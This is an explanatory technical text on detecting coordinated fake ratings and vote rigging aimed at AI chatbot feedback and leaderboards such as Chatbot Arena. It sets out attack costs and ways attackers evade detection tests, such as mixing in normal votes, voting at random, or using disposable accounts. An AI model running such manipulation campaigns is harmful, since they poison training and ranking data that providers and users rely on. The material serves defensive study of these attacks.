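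Because a distance cannot be negative, random daily variation accumulates when an analyst adds up distances over time. On a day with 200 ratings, none of them fake, the positive share will rarely be exactly 80%. It will differ by about 2.3 points on average, and the Wasserstein-1 distance is positive whether the share is above or below 80%. Over 30 such days the distances add up to about 0.68, as much as two and a half days of case A.

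Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, correct this by subtracting the distance that chance alone would produce. For a window $t$ with histogram $H_t$ and reference $H^{\text{ref}}$, the evidence is

$$d_t = W_1(H_t, H^{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_0\left[W_1(H_t, H^{\text{ref}})\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_0$ is the average over samples of the same size drawn from the reference. For ordered ratings, the analyst can calculate that average exactly from binomial probabilities. On each day of case A, with 300 ratings, the distance is 0.267 and the expected value is 0.018, so $d_t$ is about 0.248. On a clean day $d_t$ is as likely to pull the total down as up, in the sense that its average is zero.

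In a simulation with only honest accounts, the raw distance averaged 0.045 per window. After the subtraction, the average was about −0.00001, indistinguishable from zero. The correction is exact only if the reference is correct. A positive value means only that the ratings fit the reference worse than chance would explain.

### From a distorted window to the accounts in it

The evidence so far concerns a topic, not a person. Guo and colleagues deliberately keep the two apart. The first stage of their method uses only the histogram, the number of ratings and the reference, and fixes $d_t$ before anyone looks at which accounts took part. This avoids a circular argument in which the same behaviour defines the anomaly and identifies the culprits. The second stage gives each account $u$ the score

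$$S_u = \sum_t a_{u,t}\, d_t$$

where $a_{u,t}$ is the number of ratings the account gave in window $t$. An account that is merely active collects positive and negative values that tend to cancel.

Each fake account in case A gives two ratings a day for three days, so it scores 6 × 0.248, or about 1.5. Each screen-reader user in case B gets the same score. An honest account that rated the topic six times in those three days also scores 1.5, even if it gave six thumbs-up, because the formula ignores how the account voted. The score becomes useful when accounts repeatedly rate in distorted windows, since few honest users will do that by accident.

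A formula in the paper shows when this works. Suppose honest and campaign accounts are equally active, each taking part in a fraction $q$ of all windows, and the campaign is active in a fraction $p$ of them. If the average evidence is $\mu_1$ in active windows and $\mu_0$ in the others, and individual ratings have little effect on it, the expected gap between a campaign account and an honest one after $T$ windows is

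$$T\,q\,(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

The gap disappears as $p$ approaches 1, because honest accounts then meet the same evidence as campaign accounts.

Guo and colleagues confirmed this with 20,000 simulated honest accounts and 2,000 campaign accounts over 4,000 windows. When the campaign was active 20% of the time, the score separated the groups perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 1.000, compared with 0.513 for a simple count of each account's activity. The score's ROC-AUC fell to 0.742 when the campaign was active 90% of the time, and to 0.507 when it never paused. In that last run, the overall distortion was still visible, but the score could no longer identify the accounts responsible. When the campaign never paused and its accounts were half as active as honest ones, the ROC-AUC was 0.103, which means the score usually ranked honest accounts as more suspicious than campaign accounts.

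The simulation had a single stream of actions. A provider with 100 topics has more information to use, because accounts that rate only the forms topic during a long campaign will still collect more evidence than people who rate a bit of everything. But these accounts will look much like honest people who use the assistant mainly for forms.

### Planted accounts in Amazon reviews

For a more realistic background, Guo and colleagues used Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They kept 31,247 products with at least 300 usable reviews each. They used the first 120 reviews of each product as its reference, the next 60 to tune the method, and the 60 after that as two blocks of 30 in which an attack could occur. In each of 30 runs, they sampled 2,000 products and attacked one block per product by changing six ratings below five stars to five stars.

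The researchers created synthetic attackers by removing the real reviewers' names from the altered reviews and assigning those reviews to invented accounts, so they knew which accounts were hostile. They did not try to find real fraud on Amazon, and they treated the real reviewers as unlabelled because some of them may well have been dishonest.

The first experiment kept the altered reviews fixed and varied only the number of invented accounts that posted them. It then tested whether the score ranked those accounts above the people who wrote the other 24 reviews in each attacked block.

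| Reviews per invented account | Number of invented accounts | ROC-AUC of the evidence score | ROC-AUC of an activity count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 0.500 | 0.498 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 0.562 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 0.626 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 1,500 | 0.706 | 1.000 |
| 16 | 750 | 0.797 | 1.000 |

The evidence score improves as the accounts act more often, but simply counting each account's reviews would have worked far better. Nearly all the genuine reviewers appeared in these blocks only once, so even two appearances were enough to identify an invented account. Guo and colleagues call this comparison descriptive for that reason. In the first row, the accounts are disposable, which means they act once and vanish. The attack distorts the ratings just as much, but the score identifies the accounts responsible no better than chance. Guo and colleagues place such campaigns outside the scope of the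 method, along with any in which the platform cannot link an account's actions to one another.

To remove the difference in activity, the researchers gave every invented account with eight reviews a twin in a copy of the data without the attack. The twin held the same eight positions, on the same products and at the same times, so the two differed only in whether the surrounding ratings had been altered. Activity could not separate them, with a ROC-AUC of exactly 0.5, while the evidence score reached 0.744. In a second product category, electronics, the evidence score reached 0.794.

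The ROC-AUC of 0.744 is based on how much the attack changed each block's distance from its reference, which requires a clean copy of the same block. When the researchers scored each copy separately, as a platform would have to, the ROC-AUC was similar, at 0.755. They also checked whether accounts scored highly only because their own ratings were part of the histogram. Leaving out each account's own review raised the ROC-AUC from 0.744 to 0.779, so the result did not depend on including it.

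A further experiment altered three pairs of ratings without changing the average of any block. Each pair kept its sum, for instance when two threes became a one and a five. A detector based on the average therefore could do no better than chance, while the Wasserstein-1 distance gave a ROC-AUC of 0.909 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence 0.967. This is the best argument for comparing whole distributions, but it applies only to scales with more than two values, because any change in the distribution of thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings also changes their average.

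### When the reference is out of date

The last 60 reviews of each product contained no planted attack, so the evidence there should have averaged zero. It averaged 0.104 stars per review, more than the 0.076 that the planted attack had added. Over eight reviews, ordinary drift would add about 0.83 to an innocent account's total, compared with the 0.61 that an attack adds.

The untouched reviews came later than the attacked ones, and the discrepancy grew with time, from 0.096 in the first block of 30 to 0.112 in the second. Drift at the time of the attack may therefore have been somewhat smaller. Even so, a product's ratings drift enough within 300 reviews to hide a change of six ratings in 30. The matched twins hide this problem because the same drift affects both and cancels out, but no provider has a matched twin for its feedback stream.

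Part of the discrepancy came from the reference, which was based on only 120 reviews. The researchers mixed each product's history with the average for the category, as though the product had 20 extra typical reviews. They also subtracted a larger expected distance to allow for errors in the reference, which reduced the average discrepancy from 0.123 to 0.104. Neither step can correct for a real change in what buyers think. With histories of 60 reviews instead of 120, the ROC-AUC for matched twins fell from 0.744 to 0.618. Guo and colleagues recommend that a platform give no score where the reference is weak, which would exclude new topics and rarely rated ones.

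Drift is probably a bigger problem for AI feedback than for kitchen products. A blender stays the same while people review it, but a provider may change its model several times a week, and each change can alter approval on every topic. Updating the reference often would let a slow campaign become part of it, as happens with expected counts, but updating it rarely would make every improvement to the model look like an attack. Leaving a random tenth of accounts on the old model for a while would help distinguish attacks from model changes, since a fall in approval in both groups cannot be due to the new version.

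An outdated reference can also make an attack look like a return to normal. The researchers varied the strength of the attack on products where both blocks contained at least nine ratings below five stars. Changing three ratings to five stars moved the average block closer to its reference, and the attackers scored lower than their twins in 82% of pairs. The ROC-AUC was 0.514 with six changed ratings and reached 0.838 only with nine. Similarly, if an operator added fake thumbs-up to a chatbot topic just after a bad update had lowered its approval, the ratings would move back towards the reference, which would hide the damage.

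Guo and colleagues also ran the test closest to real use. They mixed 1,500 invented accounts, with eight reviews each, into about 1.68 million real ones, ranked all the accounts, and counted how many an investigator would have to inspect to find half of the invented ones.

| Ranking | Accounts to inspect | Share of inspected accounts that are invented |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-1 without the subtraction | 808 | 93% |
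| Activity count | 907 | 83% |
| Wasserstein-1 with the subtraction | 5,144 | 15% |

The corrected score did much worse than a simple count. It also did worse than the uncorrected distance, probably because the uncorrected distance is a sum of positive numbers, so it grows with activity and partly measures it. The correction removes that advantage. Among the roughly 95 real accounts that also had exactly eight reviews, the corrected score placed the median invented account at the 93rd percentile. The score therefore adds some information when accounts are equally active, but it is too weak for a platform to use alone.

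The activity count did well because of how the experiment was built, since eight reviews within these blocks is rare on Amazon. In a feedback stream, many honest people give eight ratings in a week, and a count would flag all of them. The evidence score might therefore be more useful there than its Amazon ranking suggests, though nobody has published a test on chatbot ratings. Guo and colleagues found that the evidence score complements information about links between accounts. In an artificial mixture of two kinds of campaign, the evidence score alone had a ROC-AUC of 0.624, a measure of shared activity 0.750, and their sum 0.874.

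### How many votes it takes at Chatbot Arena

An analyst can compare each account's votes with how people normally vote, instead of looking for distorted topics. Chatbot Arena is the best-studied case. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then uses the votes to rank the models with Bradley-Terry scores. Because the votes do not directly train a model, the results only partly apply to a feedback stream. However, the data has the same form as preference training data, and the site has published more than a million real votes.

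Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated attacks using about 1.67 million past votes from 477,000 users. Three of the site's developers were among the researchers. Moving the fifth-placed model up one place took 322 dishonest votes, and moving it to the top took 3,127. The model in last place, 129th, needed 381 to climb four places, because it had received far fewer honest votes. According to the paper, moving a model one place takes under 1,000 votes, but in its results one heavily rated model took 3,125 votes to push from third place to fourth.

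Those figures include only votes in which the attacker's chosen model appeared. Since the site picks the models, an attacker would have to submit many more prompts than votes, 206,000 for the 3,127 votes. The site can also monitor that traffic.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker can waste much less effort by also voting on pairs that don't include the target model. Bradley-Terry scores depend on one another, so these votes can also shift the target's rank. With 20,000 votes, this approach raised a model by about 10 places, compared with about four for an attacker who used only votes on the target. The paper counts every pair shown to the attacker as a vote, so its 20,000 votes correspond to the 206,000 prompts in the other paper, not to the 3,127 votes. It also reports that a few hundred votes can be enough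 to improve a model's rank.

Both teams worked offline and reported the weakness to the site in 2024. The site's developers told Huang and colleagues that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

### Testing one account against normal voting

The defence that Huang and colleagues designed starts from a null model in which the account votes like an average honest user. If $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ are the account's votes, the test statistic is

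$$T(x) = -2 \ln \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(x_i)$$

which is large when the votes are improbable. The defender simulates many honest accounts with the same number of votes and calculates the share whose $T$ is at least as large. That share is the p-value, and the test flags the account if it is below 0.01.

In the running example, the test flags an account with six ratings on the forms topic if at least five are downvotes. It flags all 50 fake accounts, but also all 50 screen-reader users. The operator can avoid detection by having each account give four downvotes and two thumbs-up, which yields a p-value of 0.017, too high for the test to flag. Casting 300 downvotes then takes 75 accounts instead of 50, and the thumbs-up offset some of the effect.

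The test also detects only an excess of unlikely votes, not a shortage of them. If 20% of honest ratings are negative, an account that gives 100 thumbs-up in a row is very unusual, but it has the lowest possible $T$ and a p-value of 1 because each of its votes is the more likely one. The test would therefore miss a campaign to reinforce something that most users already like.

False alarms are another problem. At a threshold of 0.01, a provider with 20,000 honest accounts could flag up to 200 of them even with a correct null model, and honest users vary more than the model allows. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) lists three sources of poor votes on open platforms: people who click at random because they don't care, vote maliciously, or follow personal taste on questions without a right answer. Only the malicious votes come from an attack, but all three kinds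 can look improbable under an average voter's preferences. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported on research that found the Arena's rankings unstable even without fake votes, possibly because of noise and user error.

In the experiments, the test caught attackers who voted at random whenever their chosen model was absent. It failed against attackers who used the public ranking to vote as an average user would in those cases. Huang and colleagues therefore tried publishing a ranking with random noise added to the scores. An attacker who copies the noisy ranking votes slightly differently from honest users, who judge the actual answers. Because the defender knows what the noisy ranking looks like, it can calculate how probable the votes are under both explanations and use the likelihood ratio

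$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{\Pr(x \mid \text{attacker})}{\Pr(x \mid \text{honest user})}$$

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test catches more attackers than the likelihood-ratio test at the same false positive rate, provided the probabilities of the ratings under normal voting and under attack are both correct. Adding more noise improved detection but made the public leaderboard less accurate. A chatbot provider has an easier time because it doesn't need to publish approval rates by topic, so a campaign's operator must guess what normal voting looks like.

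Min and colleagues tested the first version of the defence, without the noise. It detected two of their attack strategies, but when one of the attackers cast about 20% of its votes normally, detection accuracy fell to 20% while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. Another strategy was hard to detect even without normal votes mixed in.

Huang and colleagues concede that no statistical test will stop an opponent who can hire enough people, and treat detection as a way to make attacks more expensive. In their cost model, an attack of $N$ actions needs $N/m$ accounts, rounded up, if each account can perform at most $m$ actions before the site blocks it. Logins raise the cost of each account, and puzzles that are hard for bots raise the cost of each action. In case A, a limit of two ratings per account on a topic would triple the number of accounts needed, from 50 to 150. The limit would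 also affect honest users. Huang and colleagues suggest basing it on normal use, for example at the median, but that would restrict half of all users.

### Discarding suspicious votes

Min and colleagues tried two other defences. One suspended any user who made the same choice many times in a row. It removed 80% of the gain for an attacker who abstained whenever the target model was absent, even when the site waited for 100 identical choices before suspending the user. An attacker can avoid this defence completely by choosing at random instead of abstaining.

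The other defence discards individual votes, regardless of how many accounts an attacker has. If past votes put one model's chance of beating another above a threshold, the site ignores any vote for the expected loser. With the threshold at 90%, the two strongest attacks still gained 9 and 10 places. At 70%, they gained 7 and 6, so even strict filtering left most of the effect.

Such a filter has the serious drawback of removing honest votes. When one model beats another 75% of the time, a threshold of 70% deletes every vote from the quarter of users who preferred the loser. On the forms topic, where 80% of ratings are positive, the same rule would delete every downvote, including the 120 that honest users cast in three ordinary days, and measured approval would be 100% in both cases A and B.

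## Measuring similarity between accounts from their ratings

Fake accounts that add enough thumbs-up to pass a test of individual accounts will still resemble one another, because they all follow the same instructions. An analyst can find that resemblance by comparing accounts in pairs.

### What counts as an item

The comparison starts with a table that has a row for each account and a column for each item. Each cell holds the number of times the account acted on the item. On a social network, an item can be a post, a hashtag or a link, and thousands of people can share the same one. Chatbot users write their own prompts and receive different answers, so almost no two accounts would share an item if every answer were a separate one. The analyst first has to group the answers into broader items.

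One way to define the items in the table is to group prompts by topic. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, converted the leaderboard's prompts to embeddings and ran a clustering algorithm, which found 600 topics, the largest with only 1% of the prompts. An item can also be a model version or a feature of the answer, such as whether it recommends a particular company. The choice determines which campaigns the table can reveal. Downvotes on every answer that cites a certain newspaper would be spread over hundreds of topics, but they would all fall in one column if the item were "cites that newspaper". Since the analyst doesn't know the target in advance, it makes sense to build several tables, one for each kind of item. Researchers call each kind an indicator.

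For ratings, the item should also include the sign of the vote. Otherwise, an account that upvotes every answer about forms would look identical to one that downvotes them all. So "forms, up" and "forms, down" are separate columns, and two accounts have a co-action only if they voted the same way.

### Two measures of similarity

Suppose the forms topic in case A includes three kinds of form, and the fake accounts also give a few thumbs-up elsewhere as cover. The table shows three days of ratings from two of these accounts, P and Q.

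| Item | Account P | Account Q | Accounts that used the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax forms, down | 3 | 2 | 80 |
| Visa forms, down | 2 | 2 | 80 |
| Benefit forms, down | 1 | 2 | 80 |
| Recipes, up | 2 | 0 | 400 |
| Travel, up | 0 | 2 | 400 |

Jaccard similarity is the number of items two accounts share, divided by the number that at least one of them used:

$$J(a,b) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

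P and Q share three of the five items that either account used, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.6. The measure ignores how often each account used an item and how popular the item is.

Cosine similarity uses the counts. It treats each row as a vector and measures the angle between two of them, giving 1 when the rows are proportional and 0 when they share no item. On the raw counts, P and Q score 0.71. Most detectors first give rare items more weight, because two accounts that share a rare item are more suspicious than two that share a popular one. The usual weighting, TF-IDF, comes from document search. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, use the version

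$$x_{aj} = c_{aj}\ln\left(1 + \frac{N}{n_j}\right), \qquad s_{ab} = \frac{x_a \cdot x_b}{\lVert x_a\rVert\,\lVert x_b\rVert}$$

where $c_{aj}$ is the number of times account $a$ used item $j$, $N$ is the number of accounts and $n_j$ is the number that used the item. With 20,000 accounts, each forms downvote gets a weight of 5.5 and each cover rating 3.9. The similarity of P and Q rises to 0.80, because the cover ratings are on popular items and now count for less.

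### Why a fixed threshold fails

A simple detector links the most similar pairs of accounts and ignores the rest. In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) kept the most similar 1 in 100,000 pairs of accounts that had tweeted about the war. They found 11 groups of six or more accounts, totalling about 540 accounts. Widely shared misleading claims were concentrated in three of the groups. The others mostly engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. One of these others repeated a call for a ceasefire that a Quaker lobbying organisation had promoted under its own name, though Elmas and colleagues suspect that bots may have helped spread it. Keeping a fixed share of pairs also means that the detector will always return some, even if the data contain no campaign.

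Setting a fixed similarity value instead runs into another problem, which is that active accounts look alike by chance. If two accounts each give $k$ ratings at random across $m$ equally popular items, their expected cosine similarity is roughly

$$\frac{k}{k+m-1}$$

If two accounts choose independently among 40 equally popular items and can rate an item more than once, the expected cosine similarity between their rating counts per item is about 0.20 when each account has 10 ratings and 0.93 when each has 500. As the number of ratings grows, the distribution of each account's ratings approaches the overall popularity of the items, so the two accounts look more alike.

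Silva and colleagues found a similar rise when they calculated chance similarities for hashtags in data from a Cuban influence operation. The median chance similarity rose from about 0.2 for accounts with ten actions to above 0.9 for accounts with 500. Two pairs of accounts in the data each had a similarity of about 0.74, so any single threshold would flag both or neither. But chance would produce a value that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair and more than 90% of the time for the more active one.

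### A null model for pairs

Silva and colleagues propose comparing each pair with random accounts that are equally active. They take a list of actions, with one account and one item on each line, and shuffle the item column. This preserves each account's number of actions and each item's popularity but removes any connection between particular accounts and particular items.

Repeating full shuffles and recalculating the weights would take too long, so the team uses an approximation. For each combination of activity levels, it draws random items from the list for two stand-in accounts and calculates their similarity, 100,000 times. If $\beta_{ab}$ of the $B$ random similarities are at least as high as the real one, the p-value of the pair is

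$$p_{ab} = \frac{1+\beta_{ab}}{1+B}$$

With 100,000 draws, the smallest possible value is about 0.00001.

Downvotes on forms make up about 0.7% of all ratings in the stream during the three days of case A. Two accounts with eight random ratings each would almost never both have six such downvotes, so P and Q get the smallest possible p-value. Two screen-reader users with the same votes get the same p-value.

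Chance also produces some very small p-values, because 20,000 accounts form about 200 million pairs. If every pair had enough ratings to compare, about 2,000 would reach the minimum p-value under the null model, which is more than the 1,225 pairs that the 50 fake accounts form.

The null model uses item popularity calculated from data that include the campaign. The fake votes raise the share of forms downvotes in the stream from 0.2% to 0.7%, which makes agreement on the campaign's target look less surprising. An analyst can avoid this by using popularity from earlier weeks.

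A harder problem is that the model does not account for shared interests, as Silva and colleagues acknowledge. Two accountants who rate only tax questions will agree far more often than shuffled accounts, even if they have never met. For ratings, one remedy would be to keep each account's topics and shuffle only the thumbs within each topic. A forms specialist with a typical mix of thumbs would then look ordinary, while an account with six downvotes out of six would still stand out, in case B as well as case A.

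### Combining the evidence

Each pair of accounts has a p-value for every indicator, and each account has many partners, which are other accounts that share at least one item with it. Silva and colleagues tried combining the indicators by either keeping the smallest p-value or multiplying them all. Multiplying lets several weak resemblances combine into stronger evidence.

They then tried four ways to combine the p-values for an account's pairs into a single score. Two use the same rules as before, taking either the smallest p-value or the product of them all. The other two discard pairs with p-values above 0.05 and treat the remaining links as a similarity network. One counts each account's links, and the other also considers how well connected its neighbours are. Multiplying p-values at both stages gave the best average results.

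The product is not a calibrated p-value, however, and it tends to make accounts with many partners look suspicious. An account with 300 partners and an unremarkable p-value of 0.5 for each gets a product of about $10^{-90}$. An account with 18 partners at the minimum p-value gets the same score. Fisher's method corrects for the number of tests, $n$, by calculating

$$M = -2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

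which averages $2n$ if the tests are independent and nothing unusual is happening. Both accounts have an $M$ of about 415. That is far above the 36 expected from 18 tests, but well below the 600 expected from 300. An account's comparisons with its partners are not independent, because they all involve its own votes, so the correction would only be approximate.

Chiang and colleagues used Fisher's method at Chatbot Arena to combine p-values for a user's successive votes. They tested it on 25 users with repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 ordinary users. At a significance level of 0.1, it flagged 13 of the first group and one of the second. They report a true positive rate of 90%, but this figure seems to be the precision (13 out of 14), since the test missed almost half of the anomalous users. *SciArena* (2025), a platform where users rate answers based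 on scientific literature, adopted the same test.

### Results on nine influence operations

Silva and colleagues evaluated their method on nine influence operations whose accounts the platform had identified. The control accounts had posted about related topics on similar dates. The indicators were reposts, hashtags and web links. The table gives results for multiplication at both stages and the number of accounts active enough to receive a score.

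| Operation | Campaign accounts scored | Control accounts scored | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 475 of 578 | 104 of 6,327 | 1.00 |
| Cuba | 428 of 503 | 1,505 of 30,099 | 0.97 |
| Ecuador | 227 of 786 | 358 of 21,137 | 0.93 |
| UAE | 2,822 of 3,658 | 450 of 10,545 | 0.88 |
| Iran 3 | 173 of 210 | 113 of 2,240 | 0.76 |
| China 1 | 124 of 699 | 1,106 of 42,120 | 0.67 |
| Iran 4 | 227 of 2,519 | 283 of 7,612 | 0.63 |
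| Iran 1 | 313 of 660 | 416 of 5,015 | 0.60 |
| Iran 6 | 148 of 209 | 700 of 16,885 | 0.34 |

The average is about 0.75, but the results range from perfect separation to worse than chance. The two variants that considered only an account's strongest partner did better on Iran 6, at 0.54 and 0.56. This may be because the control accounts shared a little with many partners.

No variant was best on every operation. A provider without labelled campaigns of its own could not predict whether the next campaign would be as easy to detect as Venezuela 1 or as hard as Iran 6.

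### Changes in an account's own behaviour

The null model ignores the order of an account's actions, but a sudden change in behavior can be a warning sign. On Dianping, for example, spammers behaved normally at first, then used their accounts in campaigns. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) measures such changes on Twitter. It represents each account's history as a string of symbols, with T for a post, r for a repost, p for a reply and other symbols for pauses. A second string records the content, such as links or images.

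In their best method for influence operations, the researchers split the strings at long pauses and compared each session with the one before. They measured the difference by compressing the strings, as a computer compresses a file:

$$NCD(s_1,s_2) = \frac{C(s_1s_2)-\min\{C(s_1),C(s_2)\}}{\max\{C(s_1),C(s_2)\}}$$

Here $C$ is the compressed length. If the second session repeats the first, the two together compress to little more than the length of one, and the distance is near zero. Histograms of these distances, with ten bins for actions and ten for content, describe each account with 20 numbers.

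A classifier then labelled each account based on the already labelled accounts whose numbers were most similar to its own. Its average F1 score over 32 campaigns was 0.88. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged accounts that belong to a campaign) and recall (the share of campaign accounts that are flagged). Methods based on shared reposts, shared hashtags and synchronised activity scored 0.53, 0.56 and 0.76. The new method scored 0.97 for Iran 6. It scored 0.94 on a network of cryptocurrency bots, where two of the simpler methods scored 0.99.

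The test conditions were favourable. The classifier learned from labelled accounts in the same campaign it was tested on, and Ariyarathne and colleagues found that patterns of change differ between campaigns. They also tried several settings and reported the best result. Half the accounts in each test belonged to the campaign, so the reported precision of 0.89 and recall of 0.88 imply that the classifier flags about 11% of honest accounts. In case A, it would find 44 of the 50 fake accounts but also flag about 2,170 honest ones, giving a precision of 2%.

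For a chatbot, the symbols could stand for prompts, thumbs ratings and comments. But if the screen-reader users in case B seldom rated anything before, their behaviour has changed too. The method also requires long histories of individuals, which reduces their privacy. According to *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic keeps conversations with a thumbs rating for longer than ordinary ones, so a provider may still have an account's ratings after deleting most records of its other activity.

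### Shared addresses, devices and payment details

Fake accounts with different ratings may still share an internet address, a device or a credit card. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by training on its answers. Anthropic linked accounts using evidence such as network addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

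These accounts were copying a model, not rating it, and Anthropic gives no error rates. Still, the case shows that at least one AI provider already looks for such links. The links can also mislead, since one network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts mixed the copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

A network (IP) address is the easiest identifier to collect, since every connection reveals one. However, many internet providers put large numbers of customers behind a single address, often without the customers' knowledge. *One IP address, many users* (Giotsas and Fayed, 2025), a Cloudflare study, reports that one address can represent hundreds or thousands of people. The practice is especially common in Africa and parts of Asia, which have fewer addresses per user. Cloudflare's customers limit traffic from these shared addresses three times as often as other traffic,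 even though bots make up a smaller share of it on average (7%, compared with 13.1% of other traffic).

In the running example, 200 honest accounts sharing one address would form 19,900 linked pairs, about 16 times as many as the fake accounts form. TF-IDF weighting helps only a little, since an address with 200 accounts still gets half the weight of an address with two. A provider should therefore identify shared addresses before using them as evidence. The classifier that Giotsas and Fayed built to do this was 98% accurate on its test data.

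A device fingerprint combines details that a website can read from a browser, such as its version, time zone and screen resolution. How well it identifies a device depends on the population. *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* (Berke, Bacis and colleagues, 2024) reviews one study in which at least 83.6% of fingerprints were unique and another, on a French news site, in which only 33.6% were. Many visitors to the first study's site had come through technology websites. Fingerprints also change quickly. In a third study cited in the paper, half the browsers had a new fingerprint within five days.

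Fingerprinting considerably reduces users' privacy because they cannot delete a fingerprint as they can a cookie. Berke and colleagues used data from 8,400 US participants to show that browser details can help predict a person's age, gender, income and race. Older and lower-income users were at greater risk of identification.

In the EU, Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires a company to get a user's consent before accessing information on their device, unless the access is strictly necessary for a service the user requested (Cantrell, 2023, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Tracking Technologies Under the ePrivacy Directive*). The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2024) build on earlier advice about fingerprinting, but the Board says they do not cover the exemptions. They therefore don't settle whether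 a provider may fingerprint devices without consent to find fake ratings.

Payment details are more stable, and a provider already holds them for paying customers. But using them to investigate ratings would connect a person's opinions to their legal identity, and free accounts have no payment details. Accounts can also share a card for innocent reasons. If a charity for blind people paid for all 50 subscriptions in case B, all the users would appear connected.

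### Most users rate too rarely to compare

Silva and colleagues scored an account only if it had at least ten relevant posts and ten different items for at least one indicator. Across the nine operations, half of the campaign accounts met this standard, but only 3.5% of the control accounts did. P and Q, with eight ratings each, would not be scored.

Honest chatbot users give even fewer ratings to compare. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 programmers who used a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, they rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. At that rate, an average user would need more than three years to give ten ratings, even though the study included only people who had made more than ten requests. Even on Chatbot Arena, which exists to collect votes, Chiang and colleagues report about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average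 of fewer than three each. *Who's in Charge?* also warns that people who give ratings choose to take part and that their conversations may differ from typical use.

Lowering the minimum brings in more accounts but makes the comparisons almost meaningless. Two accounts with one rating each have a cosine similarity of either 0 or 1, however rare the item is. If 120 honest users each cast a single downvote on forms in three days, they form 7,140 perfectly similar pairs. With 100 equally busy topics, the null model gives each of those pairs a p-value of about 0.007, which is too large to stand out among millions of pairs.

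A provider can get more data by using a longer period, although a short campaign then makes up less of each account's history. It can also infer opinions from what users write. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge whether a programmer's follow-up message sounded pleased or frustrated. This gave a positive or negative signal for about 8% of turns, 13 times as many as thumbs ratings did, so an average user would produce ten signals in about 12 weeks. The labels matched human judgement in 75% of a checked sample. This requires the provider to analyse conversations that users never chose to rate.

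Disposable accounts that each vote only once leave no voting pattern to compare, but an operator would need 300 of them to cast the 300 downvotes in case A, instead of 50 reused accounts.

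## Finding coordinated accounts from what they write

A disposable account that votes only once has no voting history to compare, but its operator had to write a prompt to get an answer and may have added a comment. An operator who needs 300 prompts will probably write a few and reuse them with small changes. Methods for detecting this reuse range from finding exact copies to matching conversations that share no words.

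### Copied and lightly edited text

The simplest search converts each comment to lower case, removes punctuation and extra spaces, and groups the comments that are now identical. It then lists each repeated text with the accounts that wrote it. Ignoring punctuation helps with real operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case in which someone removed the em dashes from a ChatGPT-generated article before publishing it, apparently to hide its origin. The search still misses copies that differ by even one word.

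Near-duplicate matching tolerates small edits. It breaks two texts into overlapping runs of words and calculates the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of runs. Suppose accounts P and Q from case A write "this answer is wrong" and "this answer is useless". Each comment has three two-word runs, and two of the four distinct runs appear in both comments, so their similarity is 0.5.

Comparing every pair of texts is slow, because 20,000 comments form about 200 million pairs. MinHash, which Andrei Broder developed in the 1990s to find copies of web pages, replaces each text with a short signature. It puts all the word runs in a random order and records the rank of the first one the text contains, then repeats this with other random orders.

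| Word run | In P | In Q | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| this answer | yes | yes | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| answer is | yes | yes | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| is wrong | yes | no | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| is useless | no | yes | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Signature of P | | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Signature of Q | | | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The signatures agree in two places out of four. In a random order, each of the four runs is equally likely to come first, and the signatures agree when the first run belongs to both comments. The probability of agreement therefore equals the Jaccard similarity. Four orders give a rough estimate, but with 128 the standard error is at most 0.044.

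To avoid comparing all the signatures, the analyst can cut each one into 16 blocks of eight numbers and compare only texts that have at least one identical block. Two texts with similarity $s$ pass this filter with probability

$$1-(1-s^8)^{16}$$

which is 95% for a similarity of 0.8, 6% for 0.5 and 0.004% for 0.2. The output is a manageable list of near-identical pairs.

Short comments produce false matches, since hundreds of honest users will write "wrong answer". A minimum length of perhaps ten words removes most of these matches, but not those from honest users who copy a shared template.

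### Reworded text and shared templates

"It skipped my street address" and "the house number and road were missing" share no two-word phrase, but their embeddings should be close together. The input is again a set of texts, and the output is the cosine similarity of each pair's embeddings. Some embedding models place text from different languages in the same space, so they can also match a comment with its translation.

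Embeddings capture what a text is about better than which side it takes. A sentence and its negation often end up close together, so the analyst should take the stance from the thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating rather than the text. It also makes sense to leave out the assistant's answers, because the same model writes them for everyone and including them would make unrelated users look alike.

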